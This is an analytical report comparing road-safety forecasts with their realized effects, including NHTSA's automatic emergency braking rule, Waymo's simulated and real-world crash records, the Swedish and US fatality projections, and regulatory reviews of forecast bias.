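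The forecast began with nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, which killed 1,798 people. NHTSA kept only crashes between two light vehicles in which the striking vehicle was travelling straight ahead at less than about 90 mph. That left an average of 1.12 million crashes and 394 deaths a year between 2016 and 2019. This excluded about half of the crashes but 78% of the deaths, probably because the deadliest rear-end crashes often involve heavy trucks or several vehicles. NHTSA also counted 2,508 pedestrian deaths a year in crashes where the front of a light vehicle moving straight ahead hit someone.

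| Part of the rule | Deaths in target population | Forecast lives saved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles | 394 | 124 | 31% |
| Braking for pedestrians | 2,508 | 238 | 9% |
| Total | 2,902 | 362 | 12% |

NHTSA also forecast that the rule would prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. All these benefits are totals over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. Once every vehicle on the road meets the standard, the benefits in each calendar year would roughly equal those totals.

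The 31% forecast and the 49% that PARTS measured describe different comparisons, so the gap between them doesn't show that the forecast is too low. PARTS compared cars that had automatic brakes with cars that did not. In its cost estimates, NHTSA assumed that all new cars would have some kind of automatic brake anyway, so the rule's effect is the improvement from ordinary automatic brakes to ones that meet the standard. No one can estimate that improvement retrospectively until enough cars that meet the standard are on the road.

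Braking in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur, is the part of the forecast most open to doubt. In comparing alternative rules, NHTSA combined deaths and injuries into "equivalent lives" and estimated that a rule requiring automatic braking only for vehicles ahead would save 314–388. Adding pedestrian braking in daylight raised the estimate to 384–473, and adding it in darkness raised it to 517–638. About two thirds of the estimated benefit from pedestrian braking therefore depends on performance in the dark.

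On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. According to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication.

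The dispute over the rule began before the extension was proposed. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024 and that the agency left it largely unchanged that November. Their trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. The association's president had said that the rule "won't really improve driver or pedestrian safety". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay".

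By NHTSA's figures, two more model years without the standard would lead to up to 724 more deaths over the lifetimes of those vehicles. The actual number would be lower, since some manufacturers will meet the standard early, and lower still if the forecast for darkness is too high. NHTSA put the rule's benefits at 17 to 22 times its annual cost of $354 million, so they would still exceed the cost even if they were as badly overestimated as the effectiveness of the third brake light.

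## Driverless cars in simulation and on public roads

The simulations of automatic braking kept the human driver and added a system that braked shortly before a crash. A full forecast for a driverless car has to cover everything the car does, including mistakes that people rarely make. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is a useful case because it published a forecast in 2021 and later a large crash record. The parts of the forecast that road data can test have held up well. But the forecast covered only fatal crashes, which are still too rare to measure with confidence, and it left out failures that later led to recalls.

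### Replaying ten years of fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested how Waymo's system would have handled the fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran its taxis. Of the 107 such crashes from 2008 to 2017, 91 had usable records and a road layout that had not changed much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these 91 without knowing who would run the simulations or why.

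Waymo's researchers then replaced one driver at a time with their system. The initiator was the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, for example by running a red light, and the responder was the one who had to react. The researchers did not replace pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or drivers of heavy vehicles, and they excluded roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 mph. This left 91 simulated drivers in 72 crashes.

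A car that keeps to the speed limit might avoid a crash only because it arrived later than the original driver. The researchers therefore generally timed the system's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other road user never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

| Role of Waymo's system | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
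|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the four crashes that became less severe, another driver turned left across the path of the system's car. In the three that were unchanged, another vehicle hit the system's car from behind, which the car in front can do little to prevent.

To avoid the crashes behind the 100% figure, the system only had to stop at the red light, stay in its lane or wait for a gap in traffic, as its engineers had intended. The responder result is more informative because it depends on how quickly the system noticed a danger and reacted. Even so, in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as the responder, the system didn't need to brake hard or steer sharply. Scanlon and colleagues mention that the human drivers may have been distracted, or that the reconstructions may have made the crashes look easier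 to avoid than they were.

### Crashes the system might cause

Like the 1984 air-bag forecast, the study started from past crashes, so it could not count new crashes the system might cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers not to treat the results as a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety. They also simulated sensors with average performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the sensors' view.

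Waymo used other methods to look for the system's own mistakes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one that the company used on test drives with a human supervisor. Whenever the supervisor took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and checked whether it would have hit anything. This can reveal new kinds of failure, but only in situations that come up during testing.

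Across both roles, the system avoided 84 of 91 crashes (92%). Any new crashes it caused would reduce that benefit, and only a crash rate from public roads reflects both the crashes it avoids and the new ones it causes.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo must report these cars' crashes to NHTSA, and it compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published figures, and the ranges are rough estimates that treat the human rate as exact.

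| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over its first 170 million miles and 94% fewer over its first 220 million, according to Quartz (2026). The second figure includes the miles counted in the first, so it only partly confirms it.

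Waymo built its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded areas tend to have more crashes per mile. It also raised the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

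The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own crash descriptions, many of which were partly redacted.

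### Where the forecast matches the road

The closest available check compares the simulations with the road record for each type of crash. The simulations covered fatal crashes and the road figures cover crashes with any injury, so agreement between them is only suggestive.

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected for human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
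| Between vehicles at a junction | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The order is much the same in both. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had already found the same 96% reduction at junctions over the first 56.7 million miles, with a range of 87% to 99%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reaches a similar result without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers.

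In both the simulations and the road data, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes was larger when the driverless car was the one following. In the simulations, the system avoided both crashes in which it was following another vehicle and none of the three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. On the road, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

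Simulation matched road results less well for head-on crashes. The system avoided all three in simulation, but on public roads Waymo's cars have had nine head-on crashes in which an air bag inflated, compared with 13 expected for human drivers. The difference between nine and 13 is not statistically significant.

Teoh and colleagues also provide evidence on crashes caused by the driverless system itself, which the simulations could not. They judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of its 64 crashes and possibly to another 5. Even counting all ten, the rate over 50 million miles is about 5% of the human rate for all police-reported crashes. So the system's own mistakes have offset only a small part of its safety benefit on city streets.

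This is still not a forecast ratio for fatal crashes, because the software has changed many times since 2021 and most of the driving has been outside the Phoenix area. In Phoenix, the driverless cars have had one recorded crash with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about ten. That is a 90% reduction, with a roughly calculated range of about 40% to almost 100%.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

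The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where the Insurance Institute and Waymo estimated very different injury crash rates for human drivers. Their estimates for Phoenix and Los Angeles nearly agree once Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is removed.

| City | Insurance Institute, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
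| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Waymo weighted its benchmark towards busy districts, while the Institute averaged over the whole urban area, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The weighting is reasonable, but it affects the result a lot because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. Using the Institute's rate for San Francisco, raised for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

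Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has raised this as an objection to Waymo's injury figures, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that its air bags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer because crashes with an inflated air bag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

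Some critics want Waymo's cars held to a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo argues that comparing them with the average shows what changes when its cars replace existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo also has evidence against the concern that its cars are safer only because they are newer. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

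Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be a closer match, since they do the same job in the same places. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made that comparison in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator by then. Waymo says the public data on these drivers cover too few kinds of crash for a fuller comparison.

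Another limitation of the benchmark method is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, to match police data. If a stopped robotaxi makes two other cars swerve into each other, the crash does not count against it. The same rule applies to human drivers, but robotaxis may stop in unexpected places more often than people do.

### Why deaths take so long to measure

Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Paddock's 2016 estimate that a driverless fleet would have to cover more than 10 billion miles to show a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes. A short calculation gives a figure of that size. Suppose the fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, who would cause *K* deaths over the same distance. The expected gap is 0.2*K*, and the fleet's own count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8*K*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference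 with 95% confidence, the gap has to be about 2.49 standard deviations:

0.2*K* = 2.49 × √(0.8*K*), so *K* ≈ 124

About 36,000 people die on American roads each year, in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 124 deaths would occur in about 11 billion miles.

Detecting a larger effect takes far less driving. If the fleet has no crashes of a given type, it only has to cover the distance in which human drivers would have three, because the chance of having none when three are expected is 5%. For an 80% reduction, it has to cover the distance in which human drivers would have about 6.3 crashes. The first three rows of the table use Waymo's benchmarks, and the last uses the Insurance Institute's count of 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles.

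| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no crashes | Miles needed to detect an 80% reduction | Miles needed to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 33 million |
| Air bag inflated | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.9 million | 77 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 30 million | 590 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 286 million | 5.6 billion |

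Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes to allow a reasonably precise comparison with human drivers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak for injuries because the comparison's precision depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group, which here is Waymo's cars.

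The objection is fair for deaths, because Waymo has driven too few miles to give a clear result. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but it had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance. A clear result could come soon if the true reduction in fatal crashes is around 80%, but detecting a 20% reduction would take about 20 times the present mileage, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

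### Failures outside the forecast

The clearest example of a harm that such a forecast could miss is a crash involving Cruise, a Waymo competitor that General Motors owned. Teoh and colleagues report that another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Waymo's simulations measured severity from the first impact, so they would not have counted the harm from dragging.

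Waymo has recalled vehicles over situations that the 2021 study did not test. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp-closure signs into the construction zones.

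Similar failures led to another recall in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, separately, for not staying stopped when police directed them by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

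Days before those recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

The 2021 simulations excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so neither shows how the cars behave on freeways. Crash rates also leave out errors that don't cause a crash, such as ignoring a police officer's signal. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo, among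 the companies in IIHS's study, published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

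## Which forecasting methods held up

The most accurate vehicle forecast used crash records from vehicles that already had the device, and the least accurate used three fleet trials with almost identical results. The table lists the forecasts roughly from most to least accurate. The last four rows have no forecast ratio because the forecast and the realized effect describe outcomes that are too different to compare. Ratios marked "rough" have a smaller mismatch, such as comparing deaths with injuries or one country with another.

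| Measure | Forecasting method | Forecast | Realized effect | Forecast ratio | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, cars | Crash records of early models | 35% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes | 37.8% | 1.08 | Little gap |
| Stability control, light trucks | Crash records of early models | 67% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes | 55.9% | 0.83 | Small early sample, mostly SUVs |
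| Reversing cameras | Estimate of how many drivers would look and react in time | 28–33% fewer deaths | 41% fewer injuries | 1.2–1.5 (rough) | Possibly chance, as the measured range is wide |
| Third brake light, injuries | Calculation from reaction times | About 6% fewer injuries | 4.0% fewer injury crashes | 0.7 (rough) | Probably fading novelty |
| US seat-belt laws | Belt effectiveness and expected rise in use | 12.7% fewer deaths | 6–9% | 0.5–0.7 | Careful drivers buckled up first |
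| Antilock brakes | Review of German crashes | 10–15% fewer serious crashes | 6% fewer crashes in the US | 0.4–0.6 (rough) | Unclear; the review left out harm from the brakes |
| Frontal air bags, people without belts | Expert review of past deaths | 20–40% fewer deaths | 14% | 0.35–0.70 | Too much success assumed in suitable crashes |
| Automatic braking | Counterfactual simulation | 30–50% fewer injury crashes | 12–14%, inferred | 0.25–0.5 (rough) | Brakes handle fewer types of crash than assumed |
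| Third brake light, all rear impacts | Fleet trials | 33% fewer | 4.3% | 0.13 | Mostly unexplained; some fading novelty |
| Stability control | Driving simulator | 88% fewer losses of control | 37.8% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes in cars | None | Many crashes do not start with a skid |
| Antilock brakes | Track tests | 14% shorter stops on wet pavement | No clear change in fatal crashes | None | More cars ran off the road |
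| Lane warnings | Count of relevant crashes | Upper limit only | 11% fewer relevant crashes | None | Many drivers switch the warning off |
| Driverless cars | Counterfactual simulation | 92% of simulated fatal crashes avoided | 82% fewer injury crashes | None | Deaths are still too rare to measure |

### A cautious ranking

Early crash records held up best, but that ranking rests only on evidence from stability control. They cover ordinary drivers on ordinary roads and include any crashes the device causes. They were also accurate for antilock brakes, since later data confirmed NHTSA's early finding of little net effect on fatal crashes.

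Early crash records would have been misleading for the third brake light, because the first police data showed more than three times the long-run effect. Air bag crash records were too few to be much use in 1984. Early crash records therefore work best when there are many of them and the device's effect does not depend on how common the device is.

The forecasts for reversing cameras and for injuries prevented by the brake light were fairly accurate. For both, NHTSA estimated how drivers would respond as a separate step instead of assuming that the device would work. That may be why the forecasts were accurate, but with only two cases and wide error ranges, it could also be luck.

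Expert review and counterfactual simulation performed too similarly to rank. Both start from past crashes, so they miss the crashes a device causes. Simulation did better for Waymo, where it ranked the types of crash in roughly the right order. Waymo simulated its own driving system, while the Adelaide researchers simulated sensors and brakes they had specified, so a simulation of the actual product may deserve more trust than a simulation of a design.

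Fleet trials rank last because of one device, a lamp that works only if other drivers notice it and that was still rare during the trials. A trial of a device that doesn't depend on other drivers' attention would avoid this problem. For example, the Munich taxi trial of antilock brakes was a better guide.

### Swedish forecasts for many measures at once

Many measures together reduce road deaths, and adding up their separate forecasts counts some saved lives twice. Strandroth (2015), in *Validation of a method to evaluate future impact of road safety interventions*, tested a method meant to avoid this double counting. Analysts start with a list of actual deaths and remove those they judge the expected safety measures would prevent. The remaining deaths are the forecast.

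An invented example shows why this avoids double counting. Suppose 100 people die, seat-belt reminders would have saved 30 of them, and stability control would have saved 40. Adding the two gives 70 lives saved, but if 20 people are in both groups, the true total is 50. An analyst who goes through the list of deaths and removes everyone whom either measure would have saved gets 50, because each person can be removed only once.

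Strandroth applied the method to the 332 car occupants who died in Sweden in 2000 and estimated that measures introduced by 2010 would have prevented 135 of these deaths, a fall of 41% to 197. The actual number in 2010 was 156, a fall of 53%, so the forecast ratio is 1.3. The mix of crash types among the 197 remaining deaths was also similar to the mix among the actual deaths in 2010.

If 197 deaths were expected, chance would rarely produce as few as 156. Either the measures worked better than the analysts assumed or something else also made the roads safer. Strandroth notes that the method still needs a reliable way to account for outside factors and random variation.

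The test was also easier than a real forecast because the analysts already knew which measures Sweden had introduced by 2010. They had to judge what those measures would do, but not how quickly they would spread.

*A New Method to Evaluate Future Impact of Vehicle Safety Technology* (Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues, 2012) started with the 156 deaths of 2010 and made assumptions about which technologies would spread. It forecast that deaths would fall a further 53% by 2020, a reduction of 83 that would leave about 73.

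Sweden's official count of all road deaths fell by 62, from 266 in 2010 to 204 in 2020. If deaths outside cars stayed level, deaths in cars fell by about 40%, for a forecast ratio of 0.75. The forecast was right only if deaths outside cars rose by about 21, so it was probably too optimistic, even though the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020.

### NHTSA's projection for 2020

NHTSA made a similar projection for the United States. In *The Impact of Safety Standards and Behavioral Trends*, Blincoe and Shankar (2007) estimated how fast each safety device would spread as new vehicles replaced old ones. They expected 60% of vehicles on the road to have stability control by 2020. They also assumed that each year 8% of the people still not wearing seat belts would start, which would raise belt use from 81% in 2006 to 94% in 2020.

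They corrected for double counting with a formula instead of a list of cases. If measure *s* alone would prevent a share *e*ₛ of all deaths, then:

combined reduction = 1 − (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × (1 − *e*₃) …

For the seat-belt reminders and stability control in the Swedish example, this gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, or 58 lives saved. That is closer to the true figure of 50 than the simple sum of 70, but still too high. The formula assumes that measures overlap only by chance. If people who skid off the road are also the least likely to wear belts, the real overlap is larger.

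The table compares the projection with official counts.

| Year | Deaths, projected | Deaths, actual | Trillion miles, projected | Trillion miles, actual | Deaths per 100 million miles, projected | Deaths per 100 million miles, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 41,945 | About 33,000 | 3.22 | 2.97 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 38,068 | About 36,000 | 3.68 | 3.26 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 37,906 | About 39,000 | 3.74 | 2.90 | 1.01 | 1.34 |

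The projected number of deaths for 2020 was only about 3% too low, but this was a coincidence. Americans drove 22% fewer miles than projected, and at the projected death rate, that much driving would have led to about 29,000 deaths. People drove less that year because of the pandemic, and there were more deaths per mile driven.

The comparison for 2019 is fairer. The death rate had fallen by 0.34 since 2005, against a projected fall of 0.42, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.81. But this is weak evidence that the projection was right about the safety measures, because the whole fall had happened by 2010, when few vehicles had stability control and the country was coming out of a recession. The rate did not fall over the next nine years, as the technology spread.

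The largest identifiable error was in the forecast of motorcyclists' deaths. Blincoe and Shankar noticed that these deaths had risen, fallen and risen again since 1975, apparently because baby boomers took up riding in their twenties and again in middle age. They fitted a wave with a 28-year cycle, which implied about 2,850 deaths in 2020, but the actual number was about 5,600. Belt use was also lower than forecast, at about 90%.

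### Tyre-pressure monitors

Tyre-pressure monitors are an unusual case because NHTSA forecast that its own rule would cost more than it was worth. In 2000, after a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres that came apart, Congress passed a law requiring new vehicles to warn drivers of underinflated tyres. In 2002 NHTSA estimated a net benefit of $442–480 million a year. By the final rule in 2005, it had added maintenance costs, lowered the expected benefit, and forecast a net loss of $226–915 million. All amounts are in 2001 dollars.

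The costs were higher than forecast. NHTSA had expected the hardware to add $66 to the cost of a vehicle, but engineers who later took systems apart and priced them found that it added $125. With actual retail prices for replacement sensors, the total cost for a year's new vehicles comes to $2,813 million, 1.9 times the forecast of $1,479 million.

The safety benefit of tyre-pressure monitors is hard to measure. NHTSA forecast that they would save 161 "equivalent lives" a year, a measure that also gives injuries some weight. An economist compared 467 vehicle models before and after each gained the monitors, and found about 663 fewer deaths a year during the vehicles' first five years on the road. Crashes that police attributed to tyre failure accounted for only 11 of them.

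Both figures are poor estimates of the realized effect. The 663 includes lives saved by other features introduced in the same redesigns, and stability control was becoming more common in those years. The 11 leaves out crashes in which an underinflated tyre made the car harder to control without failing.

The figure of 11 also covers only one year, while the cost covers a year's new vehicles for their whole lives. Over ten years, the same comparison implies about 128 fewer tyre-failure deaths for each year's new vehicles. That may be too high, because it assumes that manufacturers sold every model every year and because some of the older vehicles were Explorers with the defective tyres, a problem the monitors did not fix.

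At NHTSA's value of $3.5 million a life, preventing 128 deaths is worth about $450 million, less than the lowest cost estimate of about $790 million. If preventing tyre failures was the monitors' only safety benefit, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, as NHTSA had forecast. But the forecast ratio for lives saved could be almost anything below 1, or above 1 if the monitors prevented many other crashes.

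### The critique of crash-based evaluations

Most of the realized effects in this comparison come from police records of crashes. The economists Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that evaluations based on these records are too biased to be useful for policy. If they are right, both numbers in many of the forecast ratios are unreliable.

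Their central objection is that the records contain only drivers who crashed. In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 unbelted drivers crash and 10 of them die. Belts halve the risk of dying in a crash, so if belted drivers crash equally often, 5 of every 10,000 die. But if belted drivers feel safer and crash 20% more often, 120 crash and 6 die. Belts then reduce deaths by 40%, while a study that includes only people in crashes still finds a 50% reduction.

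Maheshri and Winston also object to using control-group crashes, because skilled drivers avoid some collisions that would not have been their fault. The control group therefore contains too many inattentive drivers.

As evidence of the bias, they report that crash-based studies and laboratory tests find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They prefer the state studies because these cover all drivers, including those who never crash. They concede that the two kinds of study estimate different things, but think this doesn't explain such a large gap.

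That concession matters more than they acknowledge. The 40–60% is the reduction in one person's risk from buckling up, while state studies measure how total deaths change when more people buckle up. Suppose belts are 45% effective and use rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. Total deaths then fall by only 2.9%, even if nobody drives differently. Selective recruitment, which the seat-belt evidence supports, would make the fall smaller still.

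Their supporting evidence from national trends is weak. Belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. But Americans also drove more, and total deaths include people belts cannot protect. According to Blincoe and Shankar, deaths in cars and light trucks fell by 810 between 2000 and 2005, while motorcyclists' deaths rose by 1,656.

The objection to crash records is strongest for belts and air bags, because many studies of them compare the injuries of people who have already crashed. It is weaker for stability control and antilock brakes, because NHTSA's evaluations compare numbers of crashes, which can reveal extra crashes caused by bolder driving. The agency found the rise in run-off-road crashes this way. The flaw in control-group crashes also largely cancels out when researchers compare the same model before and after it gained a device, provided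 that similar people bought both versions.

Some evaluations don't use control-group crashes. PARTS found nearly the same effect for automatic braking when it used recorded mileage instead, and Waymo's crash rates are based on the distance its cars have driven. Maheshri and Winston recommend comparing versions of the same model that gained driver aids at different times, and counting every vehicle on the road, whether or not it crashed.

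Their critique weakens one result, the ratio of 1.08 for stability control in cars. NHTSA used similar methods for the forecast and the later evaluation, so a bias common to both would cancel out in the ratio. If each overstated the benefit by a fifth, the ratio would still be 1.08. The ratio is good evidence that early crash data predicted later crash data, but weaker evidence about the number of lives saved.

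### Whether the errors lean towards optimism

Most of the vehicle forecasts were too high, but researchers may be more interested in studying failures. Reviews of many rules offer a partial check on this bias. The largest is the *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major US regulations. It covers 47 rules from 1975 to 1996 and counts a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it.

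| Rules | Benefit too high | Accurate | Benefit too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide bans and limits | 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Workplace safety | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NHTSA | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| All 47 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

The pesticide results are weak evidence about forecasting skill because OMB measured the benefit as the reduction in pesticide use, which a ban achieves by definition. Excluding those rules, 18 of the 26 forecasts that OMB could check were too high and two were too low.

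OMB considered NHTSA's record the best of any agency. Its error factors for the eight NHTSA rules convert to these forecast ratios:

| NHTSA rule | Year | Forecast ratio for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Third brake light | 1983 | 0.13 |
| Air bags, passenger side | 1984 | 0.24 |
| Air bags, driver side | 1984 | 0.40 |
| Head restraints in light trucks | 1989 | 0.48 |
| Relaxed bumper standard (benefit is lower cost) | 1982 | About 0.5 |
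| Lap and shoulder belts in rear seats | 1989 | 1.1 |
| Side-impact protection in light trucks | 1991 | 2 |
| Reflective tape on heavy trucks | 1992 | 2–3 |

The median of this list is about 0.5, so a typical forecast was about twice the actual benefit. But eight rules are too few to establish a general tendency to overestimate. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least five of the seven inaccurate ones were too high.

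OMB calls the 47 rules a "convenience sample", meaning that it used whatever evaluations existed. They make up less than a tenth of the major rules of the period, and OMB did not know why researchers had chosen to study them. The cases are also not all independent, since six of the 11 overestimates in workplace safety came from a single study.

The choice of cases can change the result. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, had found that agencies overestimated the cost per unit of benefit about as often as they underestimated it. OMB found that agencies tended to underestimate it. OMB left out nine forecasts in the institute's sample that US federal agencies had not made, and seven of those nine had overestimated the cost per unit of benefit.

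In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), Winston Harrington, one of the institute's economists, reviewed OMB's comparison. He called a much-cited estimate of the total cost of regulation "deeply problematic" and judged OMB's comparison only slightly less so.

Resources for the Future later ran a larger project. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes 34 comparisons across 24 rules and reports a slight tendency to overestimate both benefits and costs. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, ten of the project's benefit forecasts were too high, six were accurate and six were too low. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least ten of the 16 inaccurate forecasts would be too high about 23% of the time.

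The project's organisers hoped to reduce selection bias by studying entire classes of rules, but the data were inadequate. They chose most cases through competitions whose criteria included originality, which may have favoured surprising results.

Forecasts can overestimate benefits and costs for the same reason. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for six. Often the agency had overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove, which suggests that it overestimated the benefit too. Similarly, NHTSA's 1984 air-bag forecast assumed more road deaths than occurred.

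An evaluator who uses the wrong baseline could badly misjudge a rule's effect. In November 2000, the US workplace safety agency issued a rule to reduce muscle and joint injuries, and forecast that they would fall from about 647,000 a year to 517,000 after ten years. Congress overturned the rule within months, yet injuries had fallen to 435,000 a year by 2003. If the rule had survived and injuries had followed the same path, an evaluator who simply compared injuries before and after the rule would have credited it with the whole fall, a forecast ratio of 1.6, even though injuries fell just as far without it.

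OMB suggests that agencies overestimate benefits because organisations tend to produce information that favours their own actions. Approval decisions can also create this pattern, even if every analyst is honest. Suppose a regulator considers 100 devices, each of which would prevent 20% of some type of crash. Analysts mistakenly forecast 30% for half of them and 10% for the rest, and the regulator requires only those with a forecast above 15%. The average forecast across all 100 devices is correct, but every device the regulator requires was forecast to prevent 30%, so its forecast ratio is 0.67.

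This effect is probably small for rules whose benefits far exceed their costs, because regulators would have adopted them even with a less favourable forecast. The benefits of NHTSA's lamp would have covered its cost even at a small fraction of its forecast effectiveness. The effect does not apply to tyre-pressure monitors, because Congress required them regardless of the forecast.

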